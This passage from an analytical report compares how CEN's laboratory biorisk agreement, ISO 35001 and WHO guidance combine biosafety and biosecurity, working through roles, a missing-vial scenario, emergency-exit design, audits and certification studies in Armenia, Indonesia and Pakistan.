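Stopping work also protects better against accidents than against theft, since the virus stays in the freezer after the experiment ends. If the freezer lock fails, the laboratory needs someone who can move the stock or cut off a person's access, and CEN does not explicitly give anyone that authority. Sandia National Laboratories' *Biosecurity Program Plan Template* (2025) partly addresses this by having top management approve each person's access to restricted materials and information.

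### How far the merger goes

CEN merged the oversight of biosafety and biosecurity more fully than it merged the daily work. One policy, one committee and one advisory role cover both, but security, facilities and, where a laboratory keeps animals, animal care each have a separate manager.

It is less clear whether ISO 35001 still requires a security manager. The headings in its clause on responsibilities cover only top management, senior management, the committee, the advisor and scientific management. ISO also left out headings for occupational health, facilities and animal care, so it seems to have cut back specialist roles in general, not just security. The text under the headings may still mention a security manager. The headings in ISO's 2026 guidance list the same five roles.

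Some users have taken the five roles as the full list. *ISO/CWA Analysis Mapping Question Sets*, a checklist from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for comparing an institute with ISO 35001, includes a question about who fills those roles but does not mention a security manager. An institute could answer that question without naming anyone in charge of security, although a later question covers how it controls the physical security of its materials.

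Sandia National Laboratories adapted the roles in its template from ISO 35001 and the World Health Organization's biosafety manual, and kept a security manager as a core member of the committee. But the manager's listed duties are mostly physical security, such as securing the building, monitoring surveillance equipment, guarding entrances and checking visitors. The advisor develops ways to reduce biosecurity risks, reviews the biosecurity risk assessments and looks for vulnerabilities. CEN had expected the security manager to contribute directly to risk assessment, but under Sandia's template the manager would contribute mainly through the committee.

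Sandia National Laboratories' template also says the advisor should be independent of those who carry out biosafety and biosecurity measures, but should help design the measures, oversee infectious waste and conduct internal audits. An advisor with all these duties would audit some of their own work.

The template's list of the advisor's duties does not include stopping work. This is weak evidence that the advisor has lost that power, because CEN also left it out of its list of the advisor's functions and put it in the binding text instead. A laboratory that writes its plan from the template should still explicitly include the advisor's power to stop work.

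### Whether one advisor can cover both fields

A merged advisory role needs either one person who understands both infection and theft, or two or more people. CEN's *Biosafety professional competence* (CWA 16335, 2011) described what a biosafety professional should be able to do and included model tasks and training. Its title mentions only biosafety, but an annex showed how to document experience of biorisk management, so CEN evidently expected biosafety professionals to do at least some of the combined work.

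ISO's replacement, ISO/TS 5441, has a broader title, *Competence requirements for biorisk management advisors*. Biosafety experts from different countries designed it, building on CWA 16335, according to the European Biosafety Association's course description, *About ISO/TS5441:2024 Competence Requirements for Biorisk Management Advisors*. ISO published the final text in May 2024 (ISO, 2024).

The draft that ISO circulated that January requires advisors to understand the risks and threats of handling, storing, securing and transporting biological materials. They must also know enough science to advise managers and staff on the hazards, and should know about past incidents that shaped biosafety and biosecurity practices. The draft gives less attention to security in general, which a note lists with occupational health, chemical safety and radiation safety as related areas in which an organization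 can also require basic knowledge.

Under the draft, an organization may need several advisors, each with only some of the competencies. CEN had also allowed for more than one. A laboratory could therefore appoint a biosafety specialist and a biosecurity specialist and still have a merged system. These documents set out what an advisor should know, which may be quite different from what working biosafety officers know about security.

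Biosafety expertise arguably dominates the merged roles. ISO gives six biosafety titles as examples of advisors, along with "biosecurity officers" and several more general occupations. Sandia National Laboratories repeats the six biosafety titles but omits the biosecurity officers. CDC treats "biosafety officers" and "biorisk management advisors" as the same people. Even the WHO's newer guidance on laboratory biosecurity assigns programme management to a biosafety committee and a biosafety officer in its section headings. People with a biosafety background know how infections happen, but a biosecurity assessment involves working out who might want a pathogen and how they would get it. A committee made up mostly of biosafety specialists may not spend long on that.

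Defenders of merged roles can reply that job titles are poor evidence of what people know. CEN used its titles only to illustrate the roles, and listed "biosecurity officer" as another possible name for the advisor. Biological knowledge matters for security because someone has to identify which vials a thief could use to cause harm. If a laboratory can afford only one specialist, having a biosafety officer spend some time on preventing theft is better than having no one do it.

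This reply is persuasive when a security manager joins the assessment, because the advisor can explain the biology and the manager can explain how intruders and dishonest employees operate. It is much less persuasive if the laboratory treats ISO's five headings as a complete list of the people it needs.

### Encouraging reports and screening people

CEN's clause on human behaviour covers both trusting and screening staff. Laboratories must have a programme for managing risks from human behaviour, including how people use the building and its equipment. The notes recommend avoiding a "blame culture", so that workers are willing to report accidents, incidents and unsafe conditions, and protecting those who do. A technician who drops a tube of virus should feel able to report it, because the laboratory can't treat any resulting infection or correct the cause of an accident it doesn't know about.

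The next part of the clause requires a personnel reliability policy, which controls who has access to the facility or the work. For low-risk work, employment references may be enough. For other work, the checks may cover identity and immigration status, criminal records, finances and membership of organizations hostile to biological research, where the law allows. The laboratory must also be able to exclude people, temporarily or permanently, if a risk assessment shows it is necessary. The notes suggest cancelling passes, changing keys and access codes, cutting off access to records and, if necessary, physically removing the person immediately.

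Screening and exclusion are requirements, while avoiding blame is a recommendation that a laboratory only has to consider. A laboratory with strict screening and a poor reporting culture could therefore still conform. CDC's checklist similarly covers how an institute decides that workers are trustworthy and how it tracks incidents, but not whether workers can report mistakes without punishment. By contrast, APHL's *Competency-based Biosafety Professional Position Description Template* (2025) recommends an "open, non-punitive and safety-first culture" in which people share questions and concerns about both biosafety and biosecurity.

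A laboratory can usually both trust and screen its staff. It can check backgrounds before someone starts work, and a needle injury is little evidence of whether the injured person is honest. Health information is harder to handle. CEN recommends that the worker health programme consider stress and depression and keep the information confidential. A manager who has to judge whether someone is reliable may want the same information, and the agreement does not specify whether the occupational health doctor may share it. If workers think they could lose their access by asking for help, some won't ask. The laboratory would then know less about who might make a dangerous mistake or cause harm deliberately.

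### A missing vial

The demands conflict most directly when the same event could be a mistake or a theft. Suppose a researcher counts 49 vials of a dangerous virus, but the inventory lists 50. She may have miscounted, a colleague may have used a vial without recording it, or someone may have stolen it. CEN's agreement gives the laboratory some help at each stage:

| Stage | What the agreement provides | What it leaves open |
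|---|---|---|
| Noticing the loss | Requires an accurate inventory and periodic reviews; notes suggest numbered tubes and checks against records | How many materials need a vial-by-vial count |
| Reporting it | Requires procedures for recording and analysing incidents; notes recommend protecting people who report | Whether a possible miscount is an incident |
| Investigating | Notes recommend procedures for investigating potentially missing agents and trained people to find root causes | When to involve security staff or the police |
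| Controlling access | Requires a way to exclude people where a risk assessment shows the need | Who decides, on what evidence, and how someone regains access |

The laboratory may never notice the loss if its records are too general. For some agents, CEN accepts an inventory that gives only the location and the person responsible, which would not show that one of 50 vials was missing. The laboratory should keep more detailed records for a dangerous virus.

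It also has to define an incident. According to the notes, the definition may include exposure and accidental release, both of which are biosafety events. A laboratory that used only those examples would have no clear instruction to report a missing vial, although CEN recommends elsewhere that emergency plans cover the loss of material through theft "or any other reason".

The researcher must then decide whom to tell. Sandia National Laboratories lets each facility choose who receives reports, and suggests the security manager, the scientific manager, senior management and the advisor, among others. The facility's choice could affect how many people come forward. A researcher who is unsure of her count may be more willing to tell an advisor, who can help her recount, than a security manager, who may treat the conversation as the start of an investigation.

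The inventory can make her hesitate too, because CEN recommends recording the name of the person responsible for each material. That record helps an investigator find out what happened, but it also gives a manager someone to blame. ISO's 2026 guidance defines an insider threat as someone who uses authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. A careless researcher whose mistake caused harm could therefore count as an insider threat, although ISO 35001 uses "threat" in biosecurity only for people who mean harm.

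Suspending everyone who reports a shortfall while the laboratory investigates would discourage reports, and could make a theft harder to detect. Suspension is meant to improve security, because the person reporting has access to the freezer and perhaps to the records, and a thief might report a loss to deflect suspicion. Suppose, for illustration, that staff report 80 out of 100 shortfalls when they expect fair treatment, and 40 when they expect suspension. If one of the 100 is a theft, and it looks like any other shortfall to the colleague who discovers it, the chance that the laboratory hears about it falls from 80 to 40 per cent.

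A better first step would be to restrict everyone's access to the freezer while two other people recount the vials and check the records. This would protect the remaining stock without accusing the person who reported the problem. The laboratory could also tell staff in advance that an honest report will not, by itself, lead to exclusion. CEN's agreement allows both measures but doesn't require them.

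Such a promise would need limits. It should not protect someone who stole the vial and then reported it missing, or stop the laboratory from acting when the same person repeatedly loses track of dangerous material. In the second case, the problem may be competence rather than honesty. CEN requires close supervision until workers have shown they are competent, and a researcher who keeps losing track of material could return to supervised work without anyone treating her as a suspect.

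## Laboratory controls that serve both aims, and those that conflict

The inventory that revealed the missing vial is one of many controls that a laboratory uses every day. Some, like the inventory, protect against both accidents and theft. Others protect against only one, and a few protect against one but make the other more likely.

WHO's *Biosafety programme management* divides its templates in a similar way. It has one template each for inventory, incident reports and emergency response, but separate templates for the biosafety and biosecurity risk assessments. It also keeps the biosafety manual separate from the biosecurity plan.

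### Controls that serve both aims

| Control | Against accidents | Against theft or misuse | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Keeps out people who lack training or a vaccination | Keeps out people with no legitimate need for the material | An intruder follows a worker inside or uses a stolen pass, or an authorized person abuses their access |
| Inventory | Shows what a fire or power cut could release | Shows what a thief could take and who is responsible for it | The records are out of date, or a thief takes too little to change the count |
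| Training | Teaches people to handle organisms without infecting themselves | Teaches people to notice tampering and attempts to manipulate them | The course covers one subject well and the other barely |
| Waste inactivation | Kills organisms before they leave the building | Leaves nothing in the waste that a thief could grow | The sterilizer malfunctions, the disinfectant is too weak, or usable DNA survives |
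| Transport records | Show who had a package when it leaked | Show where a package disappeared | A signature shows who held the box, but not whether anyone opened it |

One card reader can enforce both biosafety and biosecurity access rules, but the rules exclude different people. CEN requires laboratories to control access until people comply with the vaccination policy, and recommends in its notes that they restrict biological agents to people with a "demonstrable legitimate need". A vaccinated cleaner may be safe in the room but have no reason to open the freezer, while a scientist who needs to open it may still be waiting for a vaccine. The laboratory should check both conditions before it activates a pass.

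Biosafety and biosecurity training overlap less than they seem to. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) notes that many qualifications do not cover biosecurity, so laboratories have to teach it themselves. It recommends awareness training for all staff, but restricting details of assets and response plans to people who need them. All staff can practise cleaning up a spill, but teaching them all how guards respond to a break-in would also give that information to any dishonest employee.

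Waste treatment can remove the risk of infection but leave material worth stealing. CEN recommends that laboratories have data showing that their method works under their own conditions, because protein in the waste can interfere with a disinfectant and the disinfectant may deteriorate. But the WHO warns that even after treatment kills the organisms, their DNA can remain in waste or on equipment and pose a security risk. The laboratory may therefore have to destroy the material after decontaminating it, sometimes along with the labels and containers, and must keep it secure until then.

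For transport, the WHO recommends a chain of custody, a continuous record of who holds a package between dispatch and receipt. It also recommends numbered tamper-proof tape, which helps the recipient see whether anyone has opened the box. It says that the safety rules limiting how much dangerous material a shipment may contain benefit security too. This benefit is much smaller for living organisms than for toxins, because a thief can grow more of an organism.

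### Why an inventory can miss the theft of living material

The operator of a uranium store can check for theft by weighing the stock and comparing it with the recorded amount, minus authorized removals. Measurement errors may hide a small theft, but the thief then has only a small amount. The same method mostly works for chemicals, although some evaporate or break down. Organisms multiply, so someone can take a tiny amount without leaving a visible shortfall and later grow as much as the laboratory has.

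Suppose a tube holds one millilitre of bacterial culture containing 10 million cells. A researcher removes a thousandth of it, or 10,000 cells, which is too little for anyone to notice. If the bacteria double every half hour, the researcher has about 10.2 million cells after five hours. An inventory that counts tubes would not show the removal, because the original tube is still in the freezer.

Some thefts would be harder. Viruses multiply only inside host cells, so a thief would need a culture of suitable cells, and some organisms are hard to keep alive. Toxins do not multiply, so a laboratory can account for them by weight, as it would for a chemical. Inventories of living material are also hard to keep accurate because legitimate research constantly creates more of it. A count that was correct on Monday may be too low by Wednesday.

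CEN requires laboratories to minimize the quantities they hold. Smaller volumes make for smaller spills, and a stock of five vials is easier to count and guard than one of 50. The security gain is limited, though, because a thief who wants to grow the virus needs only one vial. Destroying a stock that nobody uses removes the risk of both spills and theft.

An inventory can still reveal that a whole vial has gone, and it shows which freezers need the best locks. The WHO advises laboratories to investigate any discrepancy in the records of their most dangerous material and report it to the authorities as a possible theft or loss. But a correct count is weak evidence that nobody has taken anything. To detect someone taking a drop, the laboratory has to monitor people as well as tubes. The WHO suggests having two employees remove material together to reduce errors, but the second employee could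 also witness a theft.

### Controls that serve one aim

Protective clothing serves only biosafety. It fails when it doesn't fit, when nobody maintains it, or when people rely on it instead of better controls. CEN also warns that it creates hazards, since gloves can make hands clumsy and a visor can restrict vision. Vaccination also protects the worker but doesn't make it any harder to steal from the freezer.

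The WHO distinguishes passive security measures, such as fences and locks, from active ones, which involve surveillance or intervention, such as guards and monitored alarms. Passive measures can deter or delay an intruder, but someone still has to respond if the intruder keeps going. An alarm response fails if the power is out, if the guards have learned to ignore false alarms, or if they arrive after the thief has left. CEN therefore recommends testing the whole security system, including equipment, procedures and people, instead of checking only that each device works.

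Alarm response affects biosafety when guards enter the laboratory. A guard who chases an intruder into a room where someone has just dropped a culture may need a respirator, and may carry the organism out on his boots. A laboratory should decide in advance which rooms guards may enter and what they should wear.

### Where one aim gets in the way of the other

Warning signs help staff and visitors avoid infection, but they can also help a thief. CEN recommends a sign wherever entry requires vaccination. If the vaccine is for a rare disease, anyone who reads the sign can tell roughly what is in the room. Package labels raise the same problem. The WHO's answer is to put only the required standard information and labels on the outside, plus the contact details of an expert who can advise first responders if the package is damaged. Couriers sometimes open the outer packaging to add dry ice, so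 the contents should not be identifiable at that point either. The name and quantity of the material go in the shipping documents.

A laboratory could treat its doors in the same way, with a sign that gives the precautions and a telephone number but not the name of the organism. This works only if someone who knows which organism is involved answers the telephone at any hour, because a doctor treating an injured technician needs that information immediately.

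Incident reports can also bring safety and security into conflict. CEN requires laboratories to learn from accidents and incidents, and other laboratories could learn from them too. But a detailed report may reveal security information, such as which alarm failed. CEN recommends checking documents for details such as freezer locations before public release. The WHO says some types of incident may be impossible to publish at all, and sees the same tension in public registers of dangerous research.

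Most accident reports can leave out the sensitive details without losing the lesson. Other laboratories need to know that a certain seal cracks after repeated sterilization, but not which room it was in. Leaving out the details is harder when the lesson is itself sensitive, for example if someone finds a way to copy a common type of access card. The laboratory can replace its own cards before publishing, but others may still be using them. It would do better to warn those laboratories privately and publish once they have had time to act.

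During an outbreak, laboratories may need to exchange samples of a new virus quickly to develop tests, but CEN recommends checking that every request comes from a legitimate facility and person. The WHO lists this as a conflict but does not say what speed of exchange would be too fast. Laboratories could save time without skipping the check by checking one another before an outbreak.

Emergency responders need to enter a laboratory quickly, but visitors to restricted areas normally need permission and an escort. CEN recommends that emergency plans allow someone to override the access controls. It also suggests making written agreements with local responders and telling them about their role and the risks they may face. Firefighters who don't know the building could wash organisms out of it with their hoses. The WHO recommends regular joint training and exercises. These arrangements let responders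 enter quickly without giving every fire crew a permanent pass. But they leave the laboratory open during the emergency, so staff should check the stock and reset any shared access codes afterwards.

The WHO's emergency advice contains two further conflicts. After a suspected theft, investigators want everyone to leave the scene untouched, but a broken vial on the floor may need disinfectant at once. The template for theft puts preserving the scene first, followed by decontamination if necessary. The template for a deliberate release puts evacuating and decontaminating people ahead of preserving evidence, which makes sense because people may already have breathed in the organism.

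The other conflict arises when a laboratory may have to destroy its stock quickly, for example because of an approaching flood or a violent attack. Destruction prevents theft, but it keeps staff in a dangerous building and makes them handle pathogens in a hurry. The WHO recommends deciding beforehand what to destroy first, how few people can do it, and what to do if there is no electricity. It advises staff who meet an intruder during a break-in to avoid confrontation, run away and hide, which puts their safety ahead of protecting the stock.

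### Who decides which aim comes first

Only one sentence in CEN's agreement directly addresses conflict between biosafety and biosecurity. This sentence, a note to clause 4.4.4.8.4 on physical security, recommends coordinating biosecurity measures with biosafety measures to "manage and minimize conflicting priorities". Like the other notes, it is not binding, and it does not specify who should coordinate the measures or which aim should prevail. A security manager choosing a lock will probably read it, but it is easy to miss because a biosafety officer designing a warning sign may have no reason to look under physical security.

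Two binding passages help a little. Emergency planning must cover general safety, security and medical issues, so a plan that dealt only with fire and illness would not conform. The biorisk policy must also put biorisk management ahead of all operational requirements except "health and safety" ones, so a laboratory can't leave a freezer unlocked to finish an experiment on time. This rule does not rank biosafety against biosecurity, because biorisk management includes both, but the exception prevents a security manager from using the policy to justify locking a fire exit.

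The WHO acknowledges the problem more openly, saying that biosafety and biosecurity measures may "interfere with one another" and that a laboratory needs to decide when site security should come before containment in an emergency. It tells laboratories to set priorities according to risk and consider alternatives, but gives no fixed order of priority. That is probably right, because a rule that always put biosafety first would keep fire exits open but would also favour naming every pathogen on the laboratory door, despite the security risk.

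Setting priorities by risk requires a fair comparison between safety and security, which the WHO's advice makes difficult. The WHO says that a biosecurity assessment may disregard likelihood and consider mainly the consequences, whereas its biosafety method uses both. Suppose a laboratory compares a fire that might kill three people with a theft that might kill thousands. If it discounts the fire because fires are rare but doesn't discount the theft, it will almost always put security first. The laboratory should either estimate the likelihood of both, even if the estimate for theft is rough, or leave it out for both.

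The WHO's template for choosing biosecurity controls also has no column for whether a control makes an accident more likely, though assessors record whether it is available, effective and sustainable. A later question covers whether the laboratory has carried out or revised a biosafety assessment, and an assessor could catch a dangerous lock at that stage. Adding the column would take a few minutes and would let assessors catch the problem before the laboratory buys the lock, which would be cheaper.

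ISO's 2026 guidance adds no requirements, so it can't fill the gap with a binding rule. It gives more space to the controls, with sections on physical security, transport security and emergency plans, and a separate security risk assessment for the inventory. ISO also defines "critical systems" as equipment, software and human interactions that affect biosafety or biosecurity functions and whose failure would significantly increase biorisk. An electronic door lock could easily qualify, so the people responsible for each aim have a reason to examine it. But no heading in the guidance concerns conflicts between the two aims, so any advice on them would have to come under a particular control.

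### An emergency exit, from assessment to review

The WHO's list of security measures includes sealed windows and lockable doors at all access points, and either could trap someone in a fire. Suppose a virus laboratory's freezer room is next to a rear door that opens only with a pass. The door should let people leave quickly without giving a thief an easy way in or out.

In planning, the assessors begin with the emergencies that CEN recommends considering. Fire, breach of security and loss of power are all on the list, but as separate items. The assessors also need to combine them, because a thief could set off the fire alarm to make the doors unlock. They check the fire regulations, which CEN requires the laboratory to obey along with its other legal duties, and then compare three designs:

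| Design (illustrative) | Staff in a fire | Outsider who sets off the alarm | Employee carrying a stolen vial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass needed on both sides, even without power | May be trapped | Stays outside | Leaves a record at the door |
| Every lock opens when the alarm sounds | Get out | Can walk in and reach the freezer | Leaves with the crowd |
| Push bar inside, lock outside, separate lock on the freezer | Get out | Stays outside unless someone holds the door | Leaves with the crowd, but had to open the freezer first |

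The third design is the best of these because anyone can leave during an alarm, but the freezer holding the stock stays locked. The laboratory adds a camera at the exit and a log of each time the freezer opens. It also routes the exit around the freezer room, following CEN's advice to avoid evacuating people through areas of higher biosafety or biosecurity.

Leaving by the rear door also creates a containment problem, because people skip the room where they would normally remove contaminated clothing. Waiting inside to decontaminate would reduce the risk of spreading the virus but could kill them. The plan therefore needs a marked place outside where anyone who may be contaminated can wait, away from colleagues, until someone can help them.

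The facilities manager then has the new door fitted, which the laboratory treats as a formal change to the building. The advisor teaches staff how to use the exit and where to wait, and the security manager decides who will watch the door during an alarm. They tell the fire service which rooms contain pathogens and whom to call, but not which shelf holds the most dangerous virus.

CEN requires realistic emergency exercises at regular intervals, including security drills. A laboratory can test its controls for both aims in one exercise by sounding the alarm, timing the evacuation, and asking a colleague whom the staff don't know to try to enter through the rear door. Suppose all 12 workers get out within two minutes, but one wedges the door open for a friend and the colleague walks in. The laboratory has passed the fire drill but failed the security drill. Because the freezer lock held, the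 colleague could not have taken a vial, but he could have taken a laptop.

In the review, managers agree to add a closing mechanism and a loud local alarm that sounds while the door is open. They also ask a fire warden to watch the exit from a safe distance. These changes need a new risk assessment because, for example, the closing mechanism might make the door too heavy for someone with an injured arm. The laboratory repeats the drill and reports the results to top management at the next annual review.

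### What two separate departments might have done

The following comparison is based on reasoning, not evidence. A safety department working alone would probably have fitted the push bar, because fire regulations would require it and the department would test in its own drill how quickly people got out. A security department would probably have added the camera and the freezer lock to prevent theft. The two departments might well have ended up with the same door.

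Separate safety and security departments would have been more likely to miss what happens when the two problems occur together. A safety officer has little reason to suspect that a false alarm is the start of a theft, and might record the two-minute evacuation as a complete success. A security officer who found the door open might order a lock that takes 30 seconds to release, without considering what smoke would do to the people waiting behind it. Each decision would look sensible to the department that made it, and the other department might not hear about it until the next emergency.

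A merged system makes both problems easier to see, but people may still miss them. If biosafety specialists fill the committee, they may overlook the false alarm just as a separate safety department would. Two departments that work well together could also exchange plans before either buys a lock, and run the joint drill, without sharing a policy, a committee or a manager.

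## Audits, certification and how laboratories measured up

The emergency drill in which someone was caught wedging a door open is part of the checking half of the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. ISO 35001 requires laboratories to check themselves, and an outside auditor must also check those that want a certificate. Researchers in Armenia, Indonesia and Pakistan have measured laboratories against ISO 35001 or CEN's agreement, but finding out whether laboratories that meet the standard have fewer infections or thefts is much harder.

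### How a laboratory checks itself

An internal audit compares what people do with what they are supposed to do. The auditors must consider both the standard's requirements and the organization's own, as Morris explains in *Worth the risk?* (2024), a paper on ISO 35001 in New Zealand. Suppose a laboratory's procedure calls for two people to count the most dangerous stock every month. The internal auditor asks for the last six records and finds that one person signed two of them alone. No vial is missing, but the auditor still records a nonconformity, the standards' term for a failure to meet a requirement.

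After an incident such as a spill or a failed lock, investigators look for a cause that the laboratory can remove. If they find that the tube racks don't fit the new freezer, managers can buy different racks, but if they conclude only that a technician was careless, managers have nothing to correct beyond that person's behavior. Garbuglia and colleagues also stress weak signals, such as repeated minor equipment malfunctions, because small faults may come before a large failure.

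Corrective action then deals with the cause. In the counting example, a reminder might be enough to get the person to find a colleague next month. But if the colleague has a meeting whenever the count is due, the laboratory needs to move the count, and the auditor should check later records to see whether the change worked.

In the management review, senior managers judge how well the whole system meets the organization's objectives. Morris says they must also consider changes inside and outside the organization, and suggests a review committee of senior leaders, biosafety committee members and laboratory workers. The review therefore lets managers regularly reassess who might want to steal from the laboratory.

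A laboratory that is starting out needs a gap analysis, a clause-by-clause comparison of its current practices with the standard. Rengarajan (2010), in *Development of a tool to perform systematic gap analysis of Biosafety program*, turned CEN's 2008 agreement into 391 questions for use at Emory University in the United States. Of these, 245 cover implementation and operation, 71 checking and corrective action, and 12 the management review. She suggested scoring each answer from 0 to 5, but had not yet tried the tool on a laboratory.

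When a score counts individual answers, a high percentage can hide the absence of a whole activity. A laboratory that never held a management review could fail all 12 questions about it and still satisfy 97 per cent of the list. Researchers who later scored laboratories against ISO 35001 also added up individual items, so their scores have the same drawback.

### What an outside auditor can see

Certification audits have two stages. *Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification* (Danelyan and Tumanyan, 2025) describes them from the perspective of a laboratory that went through both. In the first stage, the auditor reads the documents, asks about the site, finds out whether staff understand the standard, and checks that the laboratory has done its own internal audit and management review. The laboratory must correct any nonconformities before it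 can pass.

The second stage tests whether the laboratory runs the system it has described. The auditor examines performance records, compliance with laws and contracts, the control of everyday processes, and how managers carry out their responsibilities. A laboratory that passes needs periodic audits to keep its certificate.

This method is good at exposing neglect. An auditor can see that nobody has updated the risk assessment since the laboratory began work on a new virus, or that three people on the access list left last year. The auditor may also learn in an interview that a technician has never heard of the procedure she is supposed to follow.

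An auditor is unlikely to discover one missing vial. If one vial is missing from an inventory of 1,000 and the auditor looks for 20 chosen at random, the chance that the missing one is among them is 2 per cent. The auditor would do better to ask when staff last compared the whole stock with the records and what they did about any discrepancy, because a laboratory with a working procedure should notice the loss itself. Even a full stock check would not reveal that someone had taken a drop from a vial and left the vial in place.

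Incident logs are also hard to interpret. A log with no entries for a year could come from a careful laboratory or from one where people are afraid to report. Deliberate wrongdoing is even harder to audit, because a thief who can edit the records has a reason to fill the gaps that a careless worker would leave.

Some limits of certification affect safety more than security. Garbuglia and colleagues write that no certification system has the authority to verify the structural integrity of a laboratory building or to assess in detail the particular work done inside. A laboratory with excellent procedures could therefore be certified despite having a cracked waste pipe.

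### A veterinary laboratory in Armenia

Danelyan and Tumanyan work at Armenia's Reference Laboratory for Especially Dangerous Pathogens, which diagnoses animal diseases and confirms results for veterinary laboratories in the country's ten regions. The laboratory acquired its building in 2016 through a programme of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense. Police guard the building, which has cameras, keycard doors, a fingerprint reader for the pathogen store and software that tracks the stock.

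In 2021 the laboratory set up a working group and brought in a consultant, who interviewed staff, read the laboratory's procedures and scored it against ISO 35001:

| Part of the standard | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Leadership | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Planning | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Support | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Operation | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Performance evaluation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
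| Improvement | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **35** | **13** |

(These are the totals in Danelyan and Tumanyan's summary. Their itemized list has 53 requirements instead of 54, with one fewer unmet under context.)

The laboratory fully met only 11 per cent of the requirements, and it did worst on planning. It had not assessed its biorisks at all. Its microbiological technique and protective equipment met the standard, so bench staff were apparently working carefully, but nobody had systematically checked whether they were taking the right precautions. The laboratory had cameras and guards, but its physical security only partly met the standard. One recommendation was to ensure that the head of the laboratory, or another authorized person, could access information from the cameras and alarms.

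The laboratory spent April 2021 to March 2022 closing the gaps. An expert under contract with the US agency gave 40 training courses on subjects such as risk assessment and incident response. Staff learned to run an internal audit, carried one out and corrected the problems they found. Some had worried about the extra workload but came to see that they already did most of what the standard required and mainly had to do it more systematically and document it.

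The project also produced 11 documents. Five describe activities that serve both safety and security: assessing biorisk, auditing the system, handling nonconformities, correcting them and reviewing the results. Three deal with protecting sensitive information, and one covers medical waste. The last two are a Biosafety Plan and a separate Biosecurity Plan, although the gap analysis had recommended a single plan. A certified system can therefore have one assessment method and one audit cycle but separate safety and security plans.

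Bureau Veritas, an inspection and certification company, audited the laboratory remotely over Microsoft Teams in spring 2022. The first stage took one day and the second took two, with six or seven hours of auditing each day. The auditors found a few nonconformities in the documents, confirmed that the laboratory had corrected them, and concluded that the system met the standard. The laboratory passed its first annual audit in 2023. A remote auditor can read records as well as one on site, but sees only what the laboratory's cameras show and can't check in person whether a door is locked.

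Danelyan and Tumanyan report that the certified laboratory did not satisfy the clause on employee health and vaccination, because Armenia lacked the legislation for such a programme. They don't explain how the auditors reconciled this with their overall finding. CEN's older rule, which barred exclusions that weaken the control of biorisk, would probably not have allowed this, because the laboratory handles animal diseases that can infect people. The article also lists a unified risk assessment method as something the laboratory still needs to create and put into practice, even though a written method was one of the 11 documents.

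This is good evidence that a well-equipped laboratory can build the system in about a year with a lot of help. It is weaker evidence about other laboratories, since the Armenian one had a modern building, earlier training and American support, and the authors acknowledge that it would otherwise have needed more time. The authors also had an interest in reporting a success, though they published some unflattering scores. The consultants who measured the gaps then guided the laboratory to certification, so the low starting scores are not an independent measurement. The article has no second set of scores, so readers can't tell whether safety or security improved more.

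### Laboratories in Indonesia and Pakistan

Two overlapping teams assessed Indonesian laboratories in May and June 2020, using the same 202-item checklist based on ISO 35001. A laboratory earned one point for a requirement that it met and could document, half a point for partial compliance, and nothing if there was no evidence. Both teams observed the laboratories and interviewed their heads. They set the threshold for a good total at 50 per cent, a figure taken from earlier research rather than from ISO.

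Lestari, Kadir and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of Bio-Risk Management System in a National Clinical and Medical Referral Centre Laboratories*, studied eight laboratories at a private centre that carries out about 130,000 tests a month. Six scored 83.9 per cent and two scored 84.4 per cent. The eight included a urinalysis laboratory and a high-containment molecular laboratory, whose risks must differ greatly, so the nearly identical scores probably reflect the organization that runs them all. Only 43 of the 202 items concern daily operation. Most of the others concern policies, committees, training and records, which laboratories in one organization tend to share.

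The centre already had certificates for quality management and for occupational health and safety, but it had not appointed a biorisk management advisor, and it lost a quarter of the points for leadership. This supports Morris's warning that certification to another management standard doesn't guarantee conformity with ISO 35001. The results for internal audit are contradictory. Lestari and colleagues write that the centre had not audited itself against the standard, but their table gives every laboratory seven of the eight points for doing so.

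Scores were much lower at a large Indonesian university, as Bowolaksono, Lestari and colleagues report in *Analysis of Bio-Risk Management System Implementation in Indonesian Higher Education Laboratory* (2021). The team assessed the 11 of the university's 214 laboratories that used biological materials. Two scored 55 and 58 per cent, and the rest between 33 and 44. All 11 got at least 60 per cent of the points for operation, but none got more than 28 per cent for leadership. The university had a general health and safety policy but no policy on biorisk, and hardly any of the laboratories had audited their biorisk management.

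In the table of university figures, the rows for performance evaluation repeat the figures for improvement, so the range of 9 to 15 per cent in the text is probably a better guide. Three of the university laboratories shared managers and received a single joint score. Both teams describe their data as self-assessment and warn of bias, and one author of the referral centre study worked at the centre.

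The Pakistani evidence is older and covers more institutions. In *A Cross-Sectional Survey to Assess Biorisk Management System in Research and Diagnostic Laboratories*, Muhammad, Sarwar and colleagues (2021) used an online questionnaire to survey 19 research and 11 diagnostic laboratories in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province in late 2016. They based the questions on CEN's agreement and a WHO assessment tool, and recruited laboratories by convenience rather than at random. Laboratories with poor practices could choose not to reply, and nobody visited those that did reply to check their answers.

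Most of the laboratories used gloves (93 per cent) and biosafety cabinets (80 per cent), but only 30 per cent reported an immunization programme and 17 per cent had an eyewash station. Muhammad and colleagues also compared the diagnostic laboratories with a 2012 survey and found improvement on all eight practices that both surveys covered, including a rise from 11 to 45 per cent in the share with a dedicated container for needles and other sharp objects. They attribute the improvement to national and international training, which is plausible, but the two surveys did not follow the same laboratories over time, and neither tested the effect of adopting CEN's agreement.

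### Whether security lagged behind safety

Since biosafety specialists often fill the merged roles, one might expect laboratories to do worse on security. The scores allow a rough comparison:

| Control | Main aim | Armenian laboratory at the start | Indonesian referral centre | Indonesian university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiological technique | Safety | Met | 2 of 2 points | 2 of 2 in every laboratory |
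| Protective equipment | Safety | Met | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 in every laboratory |
| Vaccination | Safety | Not met | No alternative for workers who refuse | No programme |
| Physical security | Security | Partly met | 3.5 of 4 | 3 or 4 of 4 |
| Personnel reliability | Security | Partly met | Not in place | No separate score |
| Inventory | Both | Partly met | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 in seven laboratories, 0 in four |

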